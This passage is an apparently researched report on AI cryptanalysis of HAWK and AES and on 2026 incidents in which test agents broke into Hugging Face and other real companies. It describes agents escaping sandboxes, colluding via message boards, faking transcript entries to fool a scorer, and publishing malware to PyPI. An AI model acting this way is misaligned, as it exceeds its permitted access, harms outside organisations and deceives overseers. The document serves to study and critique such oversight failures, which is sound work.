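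Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that if an attacker could find a symmetry (an automorphism) of the disguised grid beyond the few obvious ones, the search for the key would shrink to a grid of about half the dimension. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Pulles (2025) presented the work at a NIST conference as *Hawk: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*. Van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*.

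In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis set out the step that the model supplied. Replacing x with −x in every polynomial in B, so that 3 + 2x becomes 3 − 2x, gives τ(B). The attacker wants to find V = B⁻¹τ(B), so that B times V equals τ(B). An attacker who doesn't know B can't calculate V directly, but V satisfies two sets of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions form a new grid with n dimensions, half as many as the original grid. Here n is the number in the name (HAWK-256, HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024). V is one of the shortest vectors in the new grid, meaning one of the points nearest its origin. The attacker searches for the shortest vectors, recognises V by which of its entries are odd and which are even, and works back from it to a usable secret key.

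Nearly all the work goes into searching for short vectors. By a standard estimate, the search takes 2^(0.292β) steps, where β is the number of dimensions it must handle at once. HAWK-256's designers estimated a β of 211, which gives about 2^62 steps. The new attack needs a β of only 129, which gives about 2^38 steps, so it reduces the work by a factor of about 17 million. The factor is about 67 million using the earlier figure of 2^64 steps in Anthropic's announcement.

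HAWK's designers set HAWK-256 as a practice target for code-breakers. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the sizes meant for real use. The estimated work needed to break them falls from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, which is still far more than anyone can carry out. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

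The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, and the work cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Several copies worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert.

### How the AES attack works

NIST adopted AES in 2001. The version with a 128-bit key encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, using ten rounds of operations. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shuffles and mixes the bytes, and combines them with part of the key. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key, so cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin.

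In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini start from an attack on seven rounds that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013. The attacker first builds an enormous table of the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce. The attacker then obtains the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages under one unknown key, guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, works inward from both ends and looks for a match in the table. The older attack had to repeat the lookup for each of the 256 possible values of one guessed byte.

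The new attack avoids this repetition by exploiting the structure of the S-box, which takes the reciprocal of a byte, in an arithmetic with only 256 numbers, and then applies a simpler fixed transformation. As a result, a value d from the table and the corresponding value g from the encrypted messages satisfy g = s²d⁻¹ ⊕ s, where ⊕ is addition without carrying and s is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole collection of values. The model called this relation the Möbius bridge. It also found a fingerprint of the collection that doesn't depend on s, so one lookup replaces 256. Computing the fingerprint takes a lot of work, which reduces the gain, but further shortcuts recover part of it. The estimated work falls from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, which makes the attack about 200 to 800 times faster.

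The attacker still needs 2^105 messages. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that collecting the data was already the largest requirement, so a faster search doesn't lower the overall complexity of this version. They also describe a version that balances data, time and memory, in which the largest of the three falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

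This search also cost roughly $100,000. Early runs ended with messages that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told the model to keep going, refused to let it switch to another cipher, and asked for something worth publishing. Three days later, the model produced the Möbius bridge.

### Running an attack and arguing for one

A sceptic can test the HAWK attack without trusting Anthropic or following the mathematics. They can generate a fresh HAWK-256 key pair and give Anthropic's program only the public key. The Hacker News reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program then signs a message with the key it has recovered, and HAWK's reference software accepts or rejects the signature.

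This test covers only the practice size. The program rejects larger keys, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. Their claims about the sizes meant for use rest on a proof and an estimate of the computation needed. The proof needs no unproved assumptions, but the program takes shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. A successful run therefore makes a fundamental mistake very unlikely, but doesn't confirm every line of the theorem. The same code also recovered keys for four smaller versions, in times ranging from under a second to about nine minutes.

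Nobody can test the AES attack this way, so Nasr and Carlini tested pieces of it. They ran the whole procedure on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but skipped two steps that are too large for any computer. They built only the one table entry that should match, where a real attacker would need 2^88 entries. They also used their knowledge of the key to pick out the rare pair of messages, which an attacker would have to find among the 2^105. In a separate test they tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct value produced a match.

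They also timed the main parts of both attacks on the same machine. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 one as published. When they applied their own optimisations to the older attack, the new one was only about 115 times faster, which is below the range in the announcement. Both figures assume that the parts would combine in a full attack as the authors calculate.

The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but Nasr and Carlini took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They spent several hundred hours on it, partly because they weren't experts in cryptography and had to learn the subject as they worked. They think they could have produced the paper ten times faster if a computer could check such attacks automatically. Their inexperience also made outside readers more important for AES than for HAWK, where a working program could expose a mistake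 they had missed.

### Who saw the results, and when

Until 28 July, Anthropic decided who saw the work. It gave the attack to HAWK's authors in June, consulted academics about whether the findings were valid, and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. The announcement doesn't name these officials or companies or give the dates they received their copies.

Six outside cryptographers commented on an early draft of the AES paper. Two of them, Derbez and Jean, had written the 2013 attack, and three others, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir, had written an earlier attack that the 2013 one built on. Few people would be better qualified to review it. But Nasr and Carlini thank them only for comments, so readers can't tell how much of the argument each of them checked or whether they all accepted it.

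Anthropic also chose HAWK's designers as reviewers, but the designers had good reason to look for mistakes, because their candidate would have stayed in the competition if the attack had failed. According to Straznickas and Weis, Thomas Pornin and the other designers reviewed the paper and helped them properly credit earlier researchers for parts of the attack.

Outsiders checked another attack on HAWK while Anthropic's was still private. On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, proposed a method that repeatedly changes the problem at random until it reaches an easy version. If four assumptions held, the method would have been fast even for large keys, a far more serious break than Anthropic's. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't yet tested the assumptions. Two cryptographers, Daniel Apon and Markku-Juhani Saarinen, examined the paper, and by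 30 June the researchers had accepted that the fourth assumption did not support their conclusion.

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes one of these checks. Saarinen turned much of the method into a program over two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts to Anthropic and OpenAI models. The program succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries on a toy version of size 8 and failed in all 51 tries on size 16. Those are too few tries to prove much, but a quantity that governs the odds of success grew about 360-fold between the two sizes, far faster than assumed in the paper being checked. Apon and Saarinen could check the work without an invitation or anyone's permission because that paper was public.

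Anthropic posted its own attack on HAWK to NIST's public forum on the day it released the papers. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells reviews of firms' encryption, says a cryptographer independently confirmed the result there within about five hours. It says HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the post, and notes that they had already had weeks to study the attack. The Hacker News checked on 29 July, before the withdrawal, and found no report of an outsider running the program successfully, so the early confirmation was probably a check of the reasoning alone.

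HAWK's team agreed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a key, and said that straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would leave HAWK uncompetitive. Their agreement is strong evidence for the result, because they had the most to lose from it. However, Ducas told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that HAWK could still be used securely, though less efficiently. According to Qtonic Quantum, a forum participant had pointed out that keys and signatures for HAWK's largest version took up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, an existing standard that HAWK was meant to complement.

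The discovery may not have needed Mythos, either. In the same thread, a researcher disclosed a draft, dated 17 July, of a weaker attack developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using a different mathematical approach. Ducas says that later the same week, a human reached results similar to Anthropic's.

### Green's assessment

Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, assessed the two results the day after their release. He thought the HAWK attack was much more important than the AES one, because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and the attack came with working code. He noted that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than before and used no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks AI excels at this kind of work.

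Green called the AES result much less interesting, a modest improvement on an impractical attack from 2013. He wasn't sure how real the speed-up was, since nobody could run the full attack. Nasr and Carlini's timings reduce that doubt but can't remove it. Green still thought the technique was worth having, and he warned that specialists in either area might disagree with him.

Green's larger worry was verification, which he called the bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading ones that look real. This is much less of a problem when an attack can be run, because anyone who is sent the code can test it. For other attacks, a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, can help. But the computer confirms only the theorem as written, and it often takes an expert to judge whether that is the theorem the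 attack needs.

The AES paper illustrates his point. It contains a Lean proof that wrong guesses will rarely match the table by chance. However, the proof covers the full fingerprint, while the attack stores a shortened one. The proof also assumes that wrong guesses produce random-looking data. Nasr and Carlini therefore rely on their measurements for the rate of false matches. A reader who saw only that a computer had verified a proof could easily think that the computer had verified the attack.

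Others on the NIST forum had the same concern. Some wanted AI-assisted attacks to come with computer-checkable proofs or demonstrations on scaled-down targets. One asked for common rules for judging such claims, because nobody could check them all. Without a demonstration, even a public claim can stay unsettled. In August, Saarinen discussed a proposed attack on McEliece, a post-quantum encryption method. The researchers who proposed it had been unable to test it end to end on the codes that McEliece uses. Saarinen had found neither convincing evidence that the attack worked against the standard version nor clear evidence that it didn't.

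CryptanalysisBench, released on 20 July, compares models on 191 code-breaking tasks with automatic checking. Anthropic built it with researchers at ETH Zurich and other universities. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the paper's summary. The tasks have three tiers: schemes already broken in practice, schemes with no known practical break, and ciphers in use that are at the limit of current research. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and the freely downloadable GLM-5.2, broke 65% to 86% of the first tier. In the second tier, they broke 6 to 12 schemes at full strength and 24 to 61 scaled-down variants.

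The models may have achieved some of the first-tier successes from memory, since Saarinen notes that their training included the public archives of cryptology papers. The more telling results are those that appear to be new, such as an attack on an encryption scheme called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI. Outsiders can check Anthropic's scores by running the benchmark on any model available to them. But Anthropic helped choose the tasks, and outsiders can't test a model that it doesn't share.

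### What publication did not open to checking

Once the papers and code were public, Anthropic no longer controlled who examined them or what reviewers said. Green could dismiss half of the announcement as minor, and any cryptographer could check the proof without signing a contract. But running the HAWK program can confirm only that the attack works, not how much of it the model found by itself.

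Nasr and Carlini write that the model made its discoveries completely autonomously, yet Anthropic's account includes the human prompts that kept it working on seven-round AES. Most readers would probably call this very independent work with some important steering. Anthropic also published a record of the model's reasoning on AES, and states at the start that it is a rewrite that keeps every action but summarises the programs the model ran and the output it saw. To repeat the experiment, an outsider would need access to Mythos Preview and about $100,000 of computing. As with the OpenBSD flaw, a reader would also need to know about the searches that failed.

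In its July announcement, Anthropic mentioned other attacks without releasing the evidence for them. It said that the model could recover the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices that normally has 24 rounds, from fewer than 2^30 messages. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs. Anthropic was confident of the result because the attack ran from start to finish on a desktop computer, but until it released the program, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of the run. It also reported a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher and small gains against three other methods, with details to follow.

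Anthropic could publish the HAWK and AES attacks safely because no product used HAWK and nobody encrypts with seven rounds of AES. Publishing a working attack on a cipher in daily use would be at least as dangerous as publishing an unrepaired software flaw. Anthropic raised this problem in July and said that academia, government and industry would have to help solve it. The problem became pressing later in the year, when the November papers on lattice problems appeared and developers reported encryption weaknesses to governments but did not publish them.

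## The review of OpenAI's test that led to an attack on Hugging Face

Anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the published code. But the evidence of an accident inside an AI company is in its own records, so outsiders can investigate only with the company's help. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's hacking tests got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the models had done. Their report includes findings that are unflattering to OpenAI and hard to reconcile with its own account. However, OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed on the questions with them, and could cut material from their report.

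### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must build a working exploit for a named flaw in a program. As in other capture-the-flag tests, the model must submit a flag to pass. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of its models as agents, which can run programs and pursue a task for days without supervision. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents weren't supposed to reach the open internet or each other.

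Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways around them, and some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents on an internal server that supplied software to all of them. They also reached the internet through that server. On 10 July they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take control of parts of the company's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

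OpenAI didn't notice the break-in at the time. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents that were now attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, realised that OpenAI's own models were probably responsible for the break-in, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

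### An adviser and an outside inquiry

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, as an adviser to "validate key findings" and help identify changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. OpenAI also lists CrowdStrike among the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers, partly because this can help keep the work confidential if someone sues. OpenAI doesn't say which findings CrowdStrike validated, what evidence it saw or whether it disagreed with anything. CrowdStrike may well have done thorough work, but readers can't treat its involvement as evidence for any particular claim in OpenAI's report.

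METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, assessed how the models had behaved and wrote their own report. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI. Outsiders can judge their work, unlike CrowdStrike's, because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms, data and mistakes in some detail.

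### The terms

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked the investigators to add a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

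Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine whether the accident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had suggested all three subjects in its own proposal for investigating such accidents. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies.

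OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The period is sensible for a study of that attack but too short for a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents, because agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

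METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators value this use at roughly $400,000, and they could not have read so much material without it. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use the models to ten times its original level.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the research model. The restriction may have been a sound precaution, but it meant that no outsider could change the instructions or the task to see whether the model behaved differently.

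OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms, so it could not have hidden the limits of the review. The confidentiality clauses that OpenAI has published for other assessors would let a developer hide such limits. The investigators could also tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and they state on the first page that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

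### How two days became six

The review was originally planned as two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, plus the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know what the selection left out.

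On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gap in the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they could match 99 of 100 messages to an agent or to a script that an agent had written.

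OpenAI confirmed that its first selection was incomplete and supplied a better one, though a developer that wanted only a favourable quotation could have stopped after the first visit. The investigators say they learned of the successful log tampering only on the third visit. But they needed OpenAI's agreement for each visit. If OpenAI had refused, they could have reported that material was missing but could not have obtained it.

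### What the agents were trying to do

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The agents divided up the work, took assignments from agents that acted as coordinators, and developed rules for pausing or vetoing actions. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

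Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick an automatic scorer. Public accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks without touching Hugging Face.

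The figures for motive are less certain than the counts of agents. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The better argument that the scorer was the main motive is that most agents could already produce the flags, so they had little to gain from stolen answers.

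The same belief about the scorer led agents to tamper with the records of their own work. They found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious trials. They found no successful attempt to rewrite an earlier part of a transcript, but could not rule one out.

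Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked system. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. The investigators found little reasoning by the agents about how to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks.

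### Using one of the models involved to read the evidence

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

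The investigators caught several errors. The analysis once left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another time, Sol reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second look, another copy of Sol suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. In a New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said the main trouble was that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

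The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have, and Sol had just cooperated with other agents in work it knew was forbidden. A second analysis by a different company's model would have reduced the risk of deception, though not the risk of ordinary mistakes. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI would have allowed one.

Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The number of messages comes from fairly simple searches, and the investigators could check individual faked entries by eye. Claims about how often something occurred, and especially about how rarely agents tried to deceive humans, depend much more on Sol's judgement. The investigators also warn that a sympathetic reader may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

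### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI's report is much shorter but covers a longer period, and it contains some damaging facts that the outside investigators had no permission to look for. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed under the load, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. It says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

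Preventing another such accident requires knowing why those warnings led to so little action. OpenAI admits that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and the admission is fairly credible because it hurts the company. But no outside reviewer has published a check of this part of its account, so readers can't tell whether there were other warnings.

To explain how the behaviour arose, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the research model had been rewarded for cheating and for probing systems it was not meant to touch, and that both behaviours became more common during training. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions it gives models in its products can cut their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls some of these experiments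 preliminary, and METR and Redwood could not assess them under the terms of their review.

The reports are hard to reconcile on two points. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the main reason was to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded private files belonging to a related hacking test, which would fit either motive. METR and Redwood's explanation is more convincing because the agents already had the answers. It also changes the lesson somewhat. A developer worried about stolen answers would hide them better, but these agents attacked another company to avoid being caught cheating.

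The other conflict concerns the faked records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that if OpenAI had used a scoring model, the model would have read transcripts of this kind. Neither report explains the difference. OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents couldn't reach, or it may not have counted small trials. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their review. OpenAI had read and commented on several drafts of their report.

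Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. The outside report summarizes those instructions, which told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach, so the agents weren't exploiting an ambiguity. Hugging Face had also published its own analysis in July, with code and evidence from its systems. That analysis is valuable because OpenAI couldn't edit it, but Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own machines, not why they did it.

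### Who controlled the inquiry

A week after the two reports came out, The New York Times wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the investigation, restricted it to the week of the attack and given the researchers only a few days of access. The version of the article in The Indian Express raises the possibility that the full story had still not come out. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect. Government investigators in those industries can usually demand evidence, whereas METR and Redwood needed an invitation from OpenAI.

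Critics online went further and said the inquiry was not independent. They objected that OpenAI could advertise an outside investigation while deciding what the investigators looked at and what they could publish. They also argued that METR and Redwood would be careful not to offend OpenAI because they would need its permission for future investigations.

The investigators write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside reviewers in future influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating cuts, though they stand by their substantive claims. Readers can't see which decisions were affected, so they can't judge how much the wording was softened. METR declined a fee, but that doesn't remove the pressure to keep companies willing to invite reviewers.

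The argument for the arrangement is that it produced important facts. Forlini credits the outside investigators with the counts of agents and attackers, and they also supplied the evidence on motive and tampering. OpenAI could have removed non-public details of the faked transcripts but evidently did not. In its reply to the Times, OpenAI stressed that it had invited the researchers in, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. The investigators started within two weeks of the discovery, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A formal inquiry with legal powers might have taken far longer to begin.

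This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the report is worthless, but it doesn't address the complaint about scope. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' conduct, and OpenAI investigated its own conduct. Describing METR and Redwood's work as an independent investigation of the accident, without explaining this division, would give OpenAI credit for scrutiny it didn't undergo.

After the attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it had received it, according to Fortune (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the models judged to pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents within 15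 days, and the most serious within two. In the United States, Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that such reporting was still voluntary. He believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure.

### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

In another review at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could get around it. Safeguards were outside the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry, so this review came closer to a subject that the critics wanted investigated. But it covered only the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI says its monitoring had until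 then concentrated on internal coding work, not on research runs like the one that went wrong.

The two researchers had deeper access than the accident investigators. They could read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff. They used OpenAI-issued computers that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found several weaknesses that could have allowed agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

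The public learned much less from this review. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, which appeared on 22 October, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reported that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full picture of the monitoring system.

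Developers have good reason to keep the details of a monitoring system private, since agents and attackers could both exploit them. But a sentence saying whether the cuts affected the conclusions would reveal none of those details. METR had been able to make such a statement about all four participating companies, including OpenAI, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's terms have varied between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, weeks before that model took part in the attack, it worked under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, which disclosed these terms at the top. For the accident inquiry, METR obtained the right to say whether the cuts mattered, but it had no such right for the pilot, which overlapped with the inquiry and involved the same three organisations.

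## When the outside tester causes the accident

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In other accidents that became public between July and September 2026, developers had outsourced the testing. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during tests built by one security company, Irregular. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also overstepped their limits on the live internet during a test at UK AISI. Outside testers can make a developer's results more credible, but they have to handle models running without their usual safeguards.

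### Irregular and its tests

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs. It builds imitation computer networks and has AI models attack them, usually before the models go on sale. Kovacs reported in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* that the company claimed millions of dollars in annual revenue and said it worked "side by side" with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When Irregular announced the funding in September 2025, it pointed out that OpenAI had cited its tests in the safety documents for GPT-5.

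Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement from August 2026, describes a typical job. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulated attacks, using the new model and at least one older model for comparison. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database. It had to scout the network, find private keys, copy the data and try to avoid detection.

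Irregular's engineers made up a name for the simulated target company. They normally check that nobody is using such a name, but they missed a little-known website with a matching domain. The models' instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models attacked the simulation. But the test environment also had a live internet connection, and in a handful of runs models went to the real site and broke in. Its security was so weak that, according to Irregular, most leading models could do this easily.

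### Which accidents were Irregular's

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes break-ins by three models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the target was real.

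Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found instructions for employees of a fictional company to install software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it tried to get money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

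OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Meta confirmed a case the next day. In a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Google confirmed its case only in September, after The Wall Street Journal found out about it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, one by guessing a password.

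| Developer and model | Date of accident | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini | May | July | 18 September |
| OpenAI: model not named | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |

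Irregular named no customers in its August statement. It referred to a customer's disclosure on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's post, and treated the later disclosures as the same underlying issue, which would cover OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson confirmed the Google case separately, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular's link to Anthropic's January accident is an inference. Anthropic wrote on 9 September that a single partner, which it didn't name, had built all four tests. In July it had named Irregular for three of them, so the partner is almost certainly Irregular.

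The two companies' accounts don't quite match. Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic wrote that each of its three accidents involved a different scenario. The matching name explains the attack by Opus 4.7 but not the program on PyPI. All the accidents involved an open internet connection, and neither company has clearly explained why it was open. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its partner, while Irregular notes that realistic tests sometimes need internet access. Readers can't tell whether someone chose the wrong setting or Irregular thought its customers had agreed to the connection.

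### Why discovery took months

Anthropic started looking for accidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found the first three within two days. The oldest had happened about three months earlier. Irregular hadn't noticed them, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July.

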